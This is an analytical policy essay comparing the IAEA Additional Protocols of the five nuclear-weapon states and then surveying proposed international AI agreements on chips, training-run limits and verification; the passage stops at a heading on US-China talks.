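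Britain's protocol also narrows the right to take samples at places outside the declaration. Inspectors may take them only where access would help the IAEA detect undeclared material or activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Much the same test applies to wide-area sampling. Under managed access, Britain need only let the IAEA resolve its question about the declaration, which is less than the credible assurance the model requires. The notice periods are the same as in the model.

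Uribe and colleagues report that France accepts complementary access but rejects wide-area sampling outright. Their table also lists a protocol that omits the right to enter nuclear sites, mines, waste locations and decommissioned facilities. This appears to be the French protocol, since the British one keeps versions of all these rights. If so, inspectors in France would have access mainly to research laboratories and factories, and to other places for sampling.

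The American protocol contains every right of access in the model, including wide-area sampling. All of them are subject to the national security exclusion.

### The five protocols side by side

The table uses the model's numbering. "Partner" means that a state makes the declaration only when a non-nuclear-weapon state is involved. Every "yes" in the American column is subject to the exclusion. The British column follows the current British text. The entries for the other four countries come from Uribe and colleagues, except for the corrected Russian date and the entry on China's equipment exports, which is discussed in the rotor-tube example below.

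| | United States | United Kingdom | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA circular | INFCIRC/288/Add.1 | INFCIRC/951/Add.1 (earlier 263/Add.1) | INFCIRC/290/Add.1 | INFCIRC/327/Add.1 | INFCIRC/369/Add.1 |
| In force | 6 Jan 2009 | 31 Dec 2020 (earlier text 30 Apr 2004) | 30 Apr 2004 | 16 Oct 2007 | 28 Mar 2002 |
| National security exclusion | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2.a(i) government research | Yes | Partner | Partner | Partner | No |
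| 2.a(ii) operating details | Yes | Yes, at designated facilities | Partner | Partner | No |
| 2.a(iii) buildings on nuclear sites | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 2.a(iv) listed manufacturing | Yes | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| 2.a(v) mines and concentration plants | Yes | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| 2.a(vi) raw uranium and thorium | Yes | Partner, trade only | Partner | Partner | Partner |
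| 2.a(vii) exempted material | Yes | Partner | No | No | Partner |
| 2.a(viii) certain wastes | Yes | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| 2.a(ix) equipment exports | Yes | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner (probably) |
| 2.a(ix) confirmation of imports | Yes | Partner | Partner | Partner | No |
| 2.a(x) ten-year plans | Yes | Yes | Partner | No | Partner |
| 2.b(i) private research | Yes | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner, on request |
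| 2.b(ii) activities connected with a site | Yes | No | No | No | Limited |
| Complementary access | Yes | Yes, on narrower grounds | Yes, apparently to fewer places | No | No |
| Sampling at an undeclared place | Yes | Only to help detect activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state | Yes | No | No |
| Wide-area sampling | Yes | Only to help detect activity in a non-nuclear-weapon state | No | No | No |

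Only the American protocol requires a description of the buildings on a nuclear site. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, that description helps the IAEA notice a building that serves no declared purpose.

### The British protocol after Euratom

Britain's first protocol, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005), was between Britain, the IAEA and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), which runs its own nuclear accounting system for its members. Under it, Britain declared research, manufacturing, equipment exports and future plans. Euratom declared mines, raw uranium and thorium, and exempted material. Britain and Euratom shared the entry on waste.

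Britain could not keep this arrangement once it left Euratom. It signed a new safeguards agreement and a new protocol with the IAEA on 7 June 2018. According to the IAEA, the old safeguards agreement ended on 31 December 2020 at 23:00 GMT. Both new texts entered into force at the same hour, according to a later agreement between Britain and Euratom reprinted by the legal database Lexaris, so there was no gap. The Arms Control Association's *UK Finalizes New Safeguards* (2021) reports that Director General Rafael Grossi informed the IAEA's Board of the change on 1 March 2021.

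The new protocol lets inspectors use the same techniques as the earlier one and keeps the same thresholds for uranium and thorium. The James Martin Center writes that the new protocol gave inspectors more opportunity to use safeguards techniques and set more specific quantities for reporting, but a comparison of the two texts does not support this.

The main changes are that Britain now makes every declaration itself and that its declarations cover trade with European Union countries. The earlier protocol required reports of equipment exports only when the buyer was a non-nuclear-weapon state "outside of the Community". A British company could therefore send centrifuge parts to Germany without Britain reporting the shipment to the IAEA. Euratom's accounts would not have shown it either, because they track nuclear material, not equipment. Since the end of 2020 Britain has had to report such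 shipments, so leaving Euratom slightly widened its duties.

### A factory that makes rotor tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed inside a thin-walled cylinder, the rotor tube. A factory could make these tubes without having any uranium or being anywhere near a nuclear site. Under the Model Protocol, making rotor tubes is a listed activity that a state declares under 2.a(iv), and exporting them falls under 2.a(ix). If the factory were in Japan, the Japanese government would declare its location and scale of operations even if every tube stayed there. Inspectors could ask to visit if they had a question about the declaration.

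In the five nuclear-weapon states the result depends on where the tubes go.

| | (a) Domestic use | (b) Joint project with a non-nuclear-weapon state | (c) Export to a non-nuclear-weapon state |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Declares the factory; inspectors may follow up | Declares the factory; inspectors may follow up | Declares the factory and each export; inspectors may follow up |
| United Kingdom | Declares nothing; normally no visit | Declares the factory; inspectors may follow up | Declares each export and probably the factory; inspectors may follow up if it declares the factory |
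| France | Declares nothing; normally no visit | Declares the factory; inspectors may follow up | Declares each export and probably the factory; inspectors may follow up if it declares the factory |
| Russia | Declares nothing; no visit | Declares the factory; no visit | Declares each export and probably the factory; no visit |
| China | Declares nothing; no visit | Declares the factory; no visit | Probably declares each export and the factory; no visit |

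The **United States** treats the factory as Japan would, unless it invokes the exclusion. If the same production line also supplies the American weapons programme, the responsible department could leave the factory out of the declaration, or let inspectors in and hide part of the line. A joint project with a foreign company would be harder to describe as an activity of direct national security significance, but the United States would still decide whether it qualifies.

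In **Britain**, the government need not declare a factory that sells tubes only to a British enrichment plant serving British reactors, because the factory has no link with a foreign fuel cycle. The IAEA could still ask to take samples there, but only if this would help it detect secret work in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The case is less clear if the enrichment plant sells to a power station in Japan, because the factory then supplies a plant that serves a foreign fuel cycle. The government could count this as a link, or it could argue that the tubes never leave Britain and no foreign customer ordered them. If it takes the narrower view, the IAEA may never learn that the factory exists.

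The joint project is simpler. Britain declares the factory and the scale of its operations, and by 15 May each year it updates the information for the previous calendar year. If a project began in January 2026, the IAEA might therefore not learn of it until May 2027. If the partner's declaration suggests a much smaller project than Britain's does, inspectors can ask to see the factory to resolve the inconsistency. They may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records. The records are likely to be the most useful in a factory without uranium, since they could show how many tubes it made and where it sent them.

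For an export, Britain reports what it sent, how much, when, and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due within sixty days of the end of each quarter, so a shipment on 2 January should appear by 30 May. An export report does not by itself entitle inspectors to enter the factory, because the British article on access covers places that Britain identifies when it confirms an import but not when it reports an export. To gain access, the IAEA would need the factory to appear under the manufacturing entry as well. The factory probably should appear there, since supplying rotor tubes to a foreign enrichment plant links it very directly to a foreign fuel cycle.

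According to Uribe and colleagues, **France** also keeps the manufacturing and export entries, and apparently the right to visit factories. But France is still in Euratom and signed its protocol on the same day that Britain signed its first one, so the French text may contain the same exception for exports within the Community. Uribe and colleagues do not mention the exception for either country.

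A government also needs domestic law to make a private factory give it the information. France's protocol took effect in 2004, but the French Parliament passed the law applying it, *Loi no 2016-113 du 5 février 2016 portant application du protocole additionnel* (2016), almost twelve years later. The French Senate's *Rapport sur le projet de loi portant application du protocole additionnel* shows that the bill included criminal penalties.

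**Russia** declares the factory if it works on a joint project, and reports exports of its tubes. A news report in Trend (2007) on President Putin's signing of the ratification law describes the same two duties, to inform the IAEA about nuclear exports to non-nuclear powers and about cooperation with them. Russia could withhold information of either kind on the ground of national interest. If the IAEA doubts a declaration, inspectors cannot visit the factory to check it.

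In **China**, whether the joint project must be declared also depends on whether the partners are making tubes or only studying how to make them. China declares manufacturing for or with a non-nuclear-weapon state. If Uribe and colleagues are right that China omits the entry on government research, China would not have to declare a government laboratory that designs a new tube with foreign scientists.

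The paper is unclear about whether China must report its exports. It says that China omits 2.a(ix), but it describes only half of that entry, the provision under which the IAEA asks a country to confirm its imports. Its table does not list 2.a(ix) among China's omissions. The James Martin Center states that China must provide information on its nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the export half has probably survived. Even if it has not, the IAEA should still hear about the tubes, because China undertook in July 1993 to notify it voluntarily of exports of nuclear equipment. A government can abandon such an undertaking more easily than a protocol.

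When tubes leave Russia or China, the IAEA can continue its enquiries in the country that receives them, if that country has a full Additional Protocol. If the tubes stay, there is no foreign purchase for another government to confirm, and neither Russia's nor China's protocol requires a declaration that could prompt the IAEA to ask about them.

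## What purposes do the five protocols serve, and how well?

Governments and analysts give four reasons for a nuclear-weapon state to accept a protocol. The state's declarations can help the IAEA find a hidden weapons programme in another country. By accepting the same duties as other states, it can show that those duties do no commercial harm, and it can encourage others to conclude their own protocols. It can also give inspectors practice with new methods.

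Britain, France, Russia and China built their protocols around detection, which is why most of their duties apply only when a non-nuclear-weapon state is involved. Uribe and colleagues say Russia and China also wanted to promote the strengthened safeguards system. The United States claims more purposes for its protocol. In 2004 the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations argued that it would show the country's commitment to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and demonstrate that other countries would suffer no commercial disadvantage. A 2006 American law added the aim of opening civil nuclear activities to the same inspections as in non-nuclear-weapon states. The idea that inspections could give the IAEA practice comes from the agency itself. When it chooses facilities under a voluntary offer agreement, it considers whether it might gain "useful experience" with new approaches or advanced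 equipment.

### How an export report exposes a silent buyer

Suppose a British company ships 500 rotor tubes on 10 February 2027 to a workshop in a non-nuclear-weapon state that has a full Additional Protocol. Britain must report the shipment by 30 May, including the quantity and where the buyer intends to use the tubes. The buyer's government must confirm the import only if the IAEA asks, and its annual declaration for 2027 is not due until 15 May 2028.

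The IAEA asks on 10 June 2027, so the government has until 9 August to answer. If it denies the purchase, its answer contradicts the British report. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a cancelled order or a buyer who gave the exporter a false address, but the IAEA now has a specific place to ask about. If the government confirms the purchase and later declares no workshop that assembles centrifuges, the IAEA can ask where the tubes went. After giving the government a chance to explain, the IAEA can seek access to the address in the report.

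The quantity matters too. Suppose the government declares that the workshop is assembling 200 centrifuges, each with one tube, and that it bought 10% extra tubes to allow for breakages. That accounts for 220 tubes and leaves 280 unexplained. Without the British report, this declaration would have looked complete, and so would a declaration of no centrifuges at all.

The same check works for joint projects, except that both governments normally have to declare these without being asked. If Britain declares a joint research project on reprocessing and its partner does not, the IAEA has an inconsistency to pursue.

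The Senate committee expected the higher risk of early detection to deter governments from starting secret programmes. The system may also prevent purchases, since a government that knows its supplier will report a sale may decide not to place the order, but nobody can count the purchases deterred.

### Do Russian and Chinese declarations add anything?

Uribe and colleagues doubt that Russia and China contribute much to this kind of checking. They write that the two countries often report what their partners already declare, and that the two countries' "statement of cooperation" benefits non-proliferation more than the information does.

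If a Russian institute and a Kazakh one run a joint project and both governments declare it honestly, the IAEA learns little from the Russian declaration that it did not already know. But a cross-check needs two accounts of the same activity, and the second can reveal that the first is false. The share of Russian declarations that repeat a partner's is therefore a poor measure of their value.

The criticism also applies better to joint work than to equipment exports. An importing state confirms an equipment purchase only when the IAEA asks, so the exporter's report usually comes first and gives the IAEA its reason to ask. A Russian report of an equipment sale is therefore new information even if the buyer has a protocol and complies with it.

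The exporter's report matters even more when the buyer has no protocol. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024. Without a protocol, these states do not have to declare factories that hold no nuclear material or confirm equipment imports. A Russian or Chinese report might be the IAEA's only official notice that such equipment had arrived. But the IAEA also has no complementary access in these states, so to follow up it would have to rely on the government's cooperation or on its rarely used power of special inspection.

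Outsiders can't easily tell how much the declarations overlap, because the IAEA must keep them confidential. Uribe and colleagues cite no actual declarations, so they presumably inferred the overlap from the wording of the protocols. That wording better supports a different criticism, that inspectors cannot check a disputed declaration inside Russia or China. In the rotor-tube example, the British declaration is worth more than a Russian one with the same content if Britain has declared the factory, because the IAEA can then go and check it.

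Cross-checking depends on the exporting government wanting the IAEA to know. If a government is secretly helping a partner build weapons, neither will declare the work. Cross-checking works best when a buyer has deceived its supplier, or when the supplier's government has no interest in protecting the buyer.

### What the IAEA concludes about the five states

The IAEA uses all this information to reach a conclusion about each non-nuclear-weapon state. For the nuclear-weapon states themselves, it concludes much less.

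The IAEA's annual Safeguards Statement gives the agency's findings for every state where it applies safeguards. For 2024, the IAEA drew a conclusion for 175 of 190 states. The other 15 had an outdated form of the "small quantities protocol", an arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material that suspends most of the usual checks. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such arrangement, so they must be among the 175.

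But the IAEA can draw conclusions only about what it has had the right to examine, which under a voluntary offer agreement is the nuclear material in the facilities it has selected from the state's list. In 2009, according to Uribe and colleagues, the United States had two facilities under safeguards, the Y-12 plant for highly enriched uranium and a store of weapons plutonium at Savannah River. A finding that no one had diverted material from those two facilities would not cover American reactors and laboratories elsewhere.

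The IAEA's strongest finding about a country is the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remains in peaceful use. To reach it, the agency must be satisfied that nobody has diverted declared material and that there is no undeclared material or activity. The EU (2026) told the IAEA's Board that, for 2025, the agency had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The two groups total 138 states, the same number that had both agreements in force in mid-2025 (IAEA, 2025). None of the five nuclear-weapon states is in either group.

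The IAEA cannot reach its broader conclusion, that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, about any of the five nuclear-weapon states. All five have material in warheads, and the United States has told the IAEA that it will keep some material and activities undeclared. A French or Chinese protocol can still help the IAEA reach that conclusion about a country such as Japan, which has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol.

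Even for other states, a protocol does not guarantee the broader conclusion. Most of the 63 are waiting for the IAEA to finish its evaluation. But in Ukraine the war has prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, and the EU expressed regret that the agency had again been unable to draw the conclusion there.

### Have American companies shared the burden?

Uribe and colleagues say that all five states aim to show that safeguards do no commercial harm, but the passage they quote in support comes from the American safeguards agreement of 1977. Of the five protocols, only the American one could provide much evidence about commercial harm, because only the United States declares work that involves no foreign country.

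A demonstration would convince a German or Japanese manufacturer only if American competitors did similar paperwork and received similar visits without losing orders or trade secrets. American companies outside the national security exclusion do broadly similar paperwork. The paperwork is much lighter in Russia and China. Uribe and colleagues conclude that both countries have a lighter burden than the other three nuclear-weapon states and all the non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

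The demonstration is weakest on visits. The IAEA has good reason to send its inspectors elsewhere, because its money is limited and, as the Senate committee itself observed, it has little to discover in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. The committee did accept that the protocol "could result in additional inspections" and wanted the United States to be ready for them. But the United States had also told the IAEA that it intended to make full and repeated use of the exclusion and of managed access. If inspectors never come, an American company will have paid to prepare for them without showing whether a visit would reveal its trade secrets.

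Much of the American effort also has no equivalent in Germany or Japan. Before the protocol could take effect, a group led by the National Security Council staff had to work out rules and guidance for government agencies and prepare places where civilian and defence work overlapped. The Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy took part, along with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Central Intelligence Agency. Officials had to decide what belonged in each declaration and rehearse how they would use managed access and the exclusion. Uribe and colleagues call this a "unique burden" and suggest that the time needed to prepare the national laboratories may explain why ratification took so long.

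This burden was real and should count in any comparison of what the parties contribute. But the United States took it on to protect military secrets, and much of it fell on government agencies and laboratories. It does little to satisfy a Japanese company that wants its American rival to face the same inspections.

The demonstration was probably most useful as a promise to other governments in 1997 that American companies would come under the new rules. It was never likely to lead to a series of inspections from which those governments could learn how burdensome the rules were.

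### Practice for inspectors

A nuclear-weapon state is in some ways an excellent place to test a new inspection method. To learn how far away they can detect a reprocessing plant's traces in the air, inspectors need a plant whose location and operating record they already know. The nuclear-weapon states have many such plants. They also have sites where civilian and secret work happen side by side, which would be a demanding test of managed access.

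The protocols make limited use of this advantage. Only the United States accepts every method in the model text, and wide-area sampling there would still need the Board's approval first. The other four protocols give the IAEA no clear right to try out wide-area sampling just to improve its technique. Any of the five states could still invite the agency to conduct a trial, which would not require a protocol.

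The clearest example of practice is the IAEA's unannounced visits to the American centrifuge plant at Portsmouth in the 1980s, which took place under the voluntary offer agreement, long before the protocols. Uribe and colleagues quote the IAEA's interest in useful experience but give no example of a method that it developed through one of the five protocols. They do describe experience it has gained by working with Euratom since 1992 to reduce duplicate inspections, train inspectors, and use equipment that reduces the need for inspectors on site. Most of Euratom's members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

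### Did the American example persuade others?

The Senate committee wrote that the American signature in June 1998 was a "significant factor" in many states' early decisions to accept the protocol. The number of protocols in force has grown.

| Date | Protocols in force | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2004 | 39 | Senate Committee on Foreign Relations |
| June 2009 | 91 | 86 non-nuclear-weapon states, from Uribe and colleagues, plus the five nuclear-weapon states |
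| 30 June 2025 | 144 | IAEA |
| June 2026 | about 146 | The IAEA figure plus Guinea and Somalia, which the EU lists as joining in 2026 |

The total for 2025 consists of 138 states with comprehensive agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states, and India.

On these figures, the total rose by about ten a year between March 2004 and June 2009, and only about three a year afterwards. The American protocol took effect in January 2009, near the end of the faster period. If ratification had been a strong influence, we might expect the pace to have picked up after that date.

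The two periods are hard to compare, so the slowdown does not rule out American influence. Much of the early growth came from states bringing into force protocols they had already signed. By March 2004, 81 states had signed a protocol, but only 39 had brought one into force. On 30 April that year, 15 members of the European Union, including Britain and France, brought theirs into force. By 2009 most of the willing states with large nuclear industries had joined. The latest to join include Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia, none of which has a nuclear industry that competes with American companies.

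It is also unclear which American decision should count: President Clinton's promise of May 1997, the signature in 1998, the implementing law of 2006 or the protocol's entry into force in 2009. According to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, Australia signed in September 1997 and brought its protocol into force that December, six months before the United States signed. Australia may have relied on Clinton's promise, or may have joined because it had supported the protocol throughout the negotiations. The Board approved Austria's protocol on 11 June 1998, the same day as the American one. That timing could reflect American influence or, equally, a joint decision by European Union members.

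Other factors also encouraged governments to adopt protocols in the same years. The IAEA has followed a plan of action to promote protocols since its General Conference called for one in 2000, and each new discovery about secret nuclear programmes gave governments another reason to join. The American effect cannot be isolated because there is no comparable group of states to show what these governments would have done if the United States had signed but never ratified. Uribe and colleagues, writing within months of ratification, acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much influence the American precedent would have.

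At least 80 other states had signed before the United States ratified, so its ratification cannot have been a condition for their signing. The American promise and signature may have mattered much more.

### The states that still refuse

The states without a protocol in force at the end of 2024 included Algeria, which had signed one in 2018. Others have political objections that inspections in the United States would do little to remove.

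**Egypt** has long been unwilling to accept further safeguards duties while Israel remains outside the NPT. This position applies to its own region the argument for universal rules that it made in the committee in 1996. **Brazil** declared in its National Defence Strategy of 2008 that it would accept no additional restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress towards disarmament. It also has a commercial interest in guarding the design of its centrifuges. **Iran** signed a protocol in 2003 and has applied it provisionally at times, but never ratified it. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 under a law its parliament had passed in response to American sanctions.

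Of these objections, only Brazil's concern about its centrifuges resembles the complaint Germany and Japan made in the 1960s. An American company's experience with inspectors might reassure Brazil that its designs would be safe, but it would not affect Israel's position or reduce any country's nuclear arsenal. Egypt and Brazil object to the division of the world into two classes of state, which would remain even if all five nuclear-weapon states accepted every inspection in the model text.

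### The review conference of 2026

The parties to the NPT had a chance to press the remaining states at the treaty's review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The conference ended without an agreed document, the third failure in a row according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

A dispute over Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February, prevented agreement. The final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last attempts at consensus failed because of disagreement on this subject, and the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the draft for adoption. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament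 looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran also blocked an attempt to agree at least on improvements to the review process.

The drafts show that the parties could agree to ask little of one another on the Additional Protocol, though it was not the main obstacle. Soldier of the Pen's *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reprints several versions side by side. The first draft called a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together the "enhanced verification standard" for a non-nuclear-weapon state that had both in force. That phrase was gone by the second revision. The final draft described concluding a protocol as a voluntary and sovereign decision, and encouraged states without one to bring one into force as soon as possible.

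The drafts do not show who wanted the phrase removed. In a statement that year, Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations acknowledged that protocols were important but insisted that signing one must remain "entirely voluntary". The EU's representative told the conference that the language on safeguards could have been stronger. In June, the EU told the IAEA's Board that it regarded a comprehensive agreement with a protocol as the current verification standard.

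Even if the conference had adopted the final draft, it would only have repeated an invitation that the remaining states had declined for years. The existing protocols remain legally binding without it. The drafters did not ask the five to widen their own protocols in any of the paragraphs on the Additional Protocol that the blog reprints. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that other states would keep their non-proliferation commitments if the five did not carry out their own duty to disarm. The next review conference is due in 2031.

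## What do current AI proposals and governments ask of the leading powers?

No treaty yet obliges a state to declare its AI chips, data centers or training runs. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. The convention addresses the risks of AI systems in general and has no rules aimed at the most capable general-purpose models. Eight of the paper's twenty jurisdictions negotiated or signed it, but this gave none of them a duty concerning such models. The only indications so far of what the leading powers might declare are researchers' proposals and the talks that the United States and China began in 2026.

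### Three kinds of agreement

The proposals try to prevent different things, so they would burden different states.

- **A non-proliferation agreement** keeps advanced AI capability from spreading to more states. Its main tool is control over chip exports, so it weighs most on states that need to import chips.
- **A development limit** restricts dangerous work by everyone, including the states already ahead.
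- **A safety-standards agreement** lets development continue as long as developers test and protect their models in an agreed way.

The NPT is mainly a non-proliferation agreement, although it also commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament. Most of the AI proposals mix elements of non-proliferation and disarmament agreements.

### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines safety standards with non-proliferation. Domestic law would require a company to notify its own government before a "frontier" training run, meaning one larger than any before it. When he wrote, governments were converging on a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training. The company would also report its large data centers, any large computing jobs for foreign customers, its safety test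 results, and how it protects its models from theft. In time, it might need permission to start the run.

An International AI Agency would write common standards and check that companies and governments keep them. Like the IAEA, it would monitor individual firms and facilities, whereas Trager and colleagues propose a similar international body that would certify whole jurisdictions. At first the agency might only check that companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later its auditors might visit data centers or monitor them remotely. Belfield describes one remote method, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer does not come back in time, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor does not learn what the chip is computing.

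Under what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified the state's regulation, so states that refused to take part would lose access. The threat is credible because many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

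The same condition formally applies to every importer, but losing imports would hurt Brazil far more than the United States, which is home to Nvidia. If the agency refused to certify American regulation, it is hard to see who would cut off American companies from American chips. The agreement would need some other sanction for the states that control the chip supply.

Belfield also discusses a US-led partnership, open to allies, that would carry out frontier training runs. He puts agreements with adversaries in the partnership's last phase. If governments built all of these institutions, the United States and its allies would run the world's leading AI project and also belong to the agency that monitors such projects.

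The same standards might apply to everyone and still be written mostly by the United States and its allies. Belfield expects the standards to come from a network of government AI safety institutes and a series of international AI summits. The network he describes consists of ten countries and the European Union, without China. The summits have had two tracks, a larger one that includes China and a smaller one for American allies. By contrast, states with and without nuclear weapons negotiated the Model Additional Protocol in the same committee.

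The scheme assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous, visible facilities. Belfield gives the example of a possible 2030 training run drawing five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. He accepts that his scenarios would be much less compelling if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computation.

### One limit and two vetoes

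The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has published the text of a possible treaty. It is mainly a development limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop work towards AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do it safely, which might take decades. Every party would accept the same limits on training:

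| Size of training run | Duty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report before starting, and wait for approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned (above 10^23 for further training of an existing model) |

The ban would cover even models trained with less compute than companies have already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

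A government would have to report each training run to a new Coalition Technical Body, including all the code and data and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff could examine the code and data under supervision and ask for copies of the model during and after training. An Additional Protocol requires far less for a centrifuge workshop, where the state declares little beyond the location and the scale of the work.

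Suppose a Japanese company plans a training run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Japan reports it, and inspectors representing the United States and China come to the data center to check that the code uses only approved techniques. Training can begin only if both countries' inspectors approve in writing. A run of the same size in California needs the same two approvals, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company's run. Japan has no vote on runs in California or Shanghai. The technical body would also pass information about declared runs to the American and Chinese governments to help with their own checks.

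The two leading powers would therefore accept the same limits as everyone else but hold most of the control. At first they alone would form the Executive Council, which appoints the technical body's head, approves challenge inspections and sets policy. Each could veto the body's decisions. As council members, they would also fund its regular budget. Scher and colleagues allow for more members but take no position on which states should join. They compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 members, and two founding states with vetoes look more like the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

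This is nearly the reverse of the nuclear arrangement. France and China declare less under their Additional Protocols than Japan does under its own, but they do not approve Japan's nuclear projects. Under MIRI's draft, Japan would have strong grounds to object to who makes the decisions, though it could not complain that the leading powers had lighter duties.

Equal limits would also affect the parties unequally. A state with no company close to 10^22 FLOP would give up only future options, whereas the United States, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, would give up its technological lead. The technical body could authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, including some above the ban's threshold, but either of the two council members could object to these too.

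The rules on chips are strict for everyone. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside a monitored facility. To find chips, governments would use mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. The voluntary offer agreements of the nuclear-weapon states would not meet this standard, since each government picks the facilities it lists.

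A little arithmetic shows how the chip limit supports the training limit. An H100 performs at most 989 × 10^12 operations per second in the number format that the draft uses, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Real training might run at half the peak speed and take four years, so nobody could break the ban in a reasonable time with one unmonitored cluster. But the same cluster would pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, even at half speed. For runs just above that threshold, the technical body would depend on an honest declaration or on someone reporting the violation.

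The draft treaty distinguishes most sharply between parties and non-parties. Non-parties could not own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, so the treaty works as a non-proliferation agreement towards them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs separate treatment because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the NPT, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

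### Proposals about verification

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier survey of ways to verify such an agreement, combines self-reporting with inspection to check three things governments might want to know: where AI chips are, whether known chips are taking part in a large training run, and whether the results of a safety evaluation are genuine. Knowing where chips are would help verify any of the three kinds of agreement. Checking for large runs mainly serves a development limit, and checking evaluations mainly serves safety standards.

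To verify where chips are, inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to a chip and estimate its position from the delay in its replies. This would not require a visit, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

To show that it has not broken the rules on training runs, a data center would have to account for so many of its chip-hours that too few remain for a violation. Suppose it has 10,000 H100s and inspectors review 30 days of use, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If they can verify jobs that used 7 million, 200,000 remain. At half the chips' peak speed, these could supply about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is too little to break MIRI's ban on new models, but more than enough for a run that the government should have reported. A large data center must therefore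 account for its chip use very precisely, and most large data centers are in the leading states.

Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their survey as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could check each other. They note that export controls make verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. They add that an agreement may not be necessary if export controls and strong security preserve the American lead.

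Baker and colleagues propose checks that would apply to large-scale computing in any state. One example rule would require developers to test whether new frontier models make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to reduce any unacceptable risk before releasing them widely. They argue that the same methods could verify many other rules.

Neither group says in its summary whether a leading power should declare more or less than other states, so the summaries should not count as support for equal or unequal duties. Both groups address how to check a declaration and leave governments to decide who owes one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) has a similar focus. It compares eight proposals for AI agreements, groups them by their verification and enforcement measures, and leaves out proposals that discuss only the design of institutions.

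| Proposal | Kind of agreement | Who declares what, and to whom | Treatment of the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Safety standards, with chip access as the incentive | Companies tell their governments about frontier runs, security, data centers and tests; an international agency monitors | Same standards, but the loss of imports hardly threatens the main supplier |
| Scher and colleagues | Development limit; non-proliferation towards outsiders | Governments report runs above 10^22 FLOP, with code and data, to a technical body | Same limits, but the United States and China hold the vetoes |
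| Scher and Thiergart | Methods for any kind | States report chips and their use; other states or inspectors check | Not addressed in the summary; the United States and China are the main example |
| Baker and colleagues | Methods for any kind | States declare large uses of AI compute, preferably through technology that protects secrets | Not addressed in the summary |

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals rely on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often replace these tools. An early agreement would then depend on visits by inspectors, which expose more secrets than a meter does, and the leading powers have the most secrets to protect.

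### The dialogue between the United States and China

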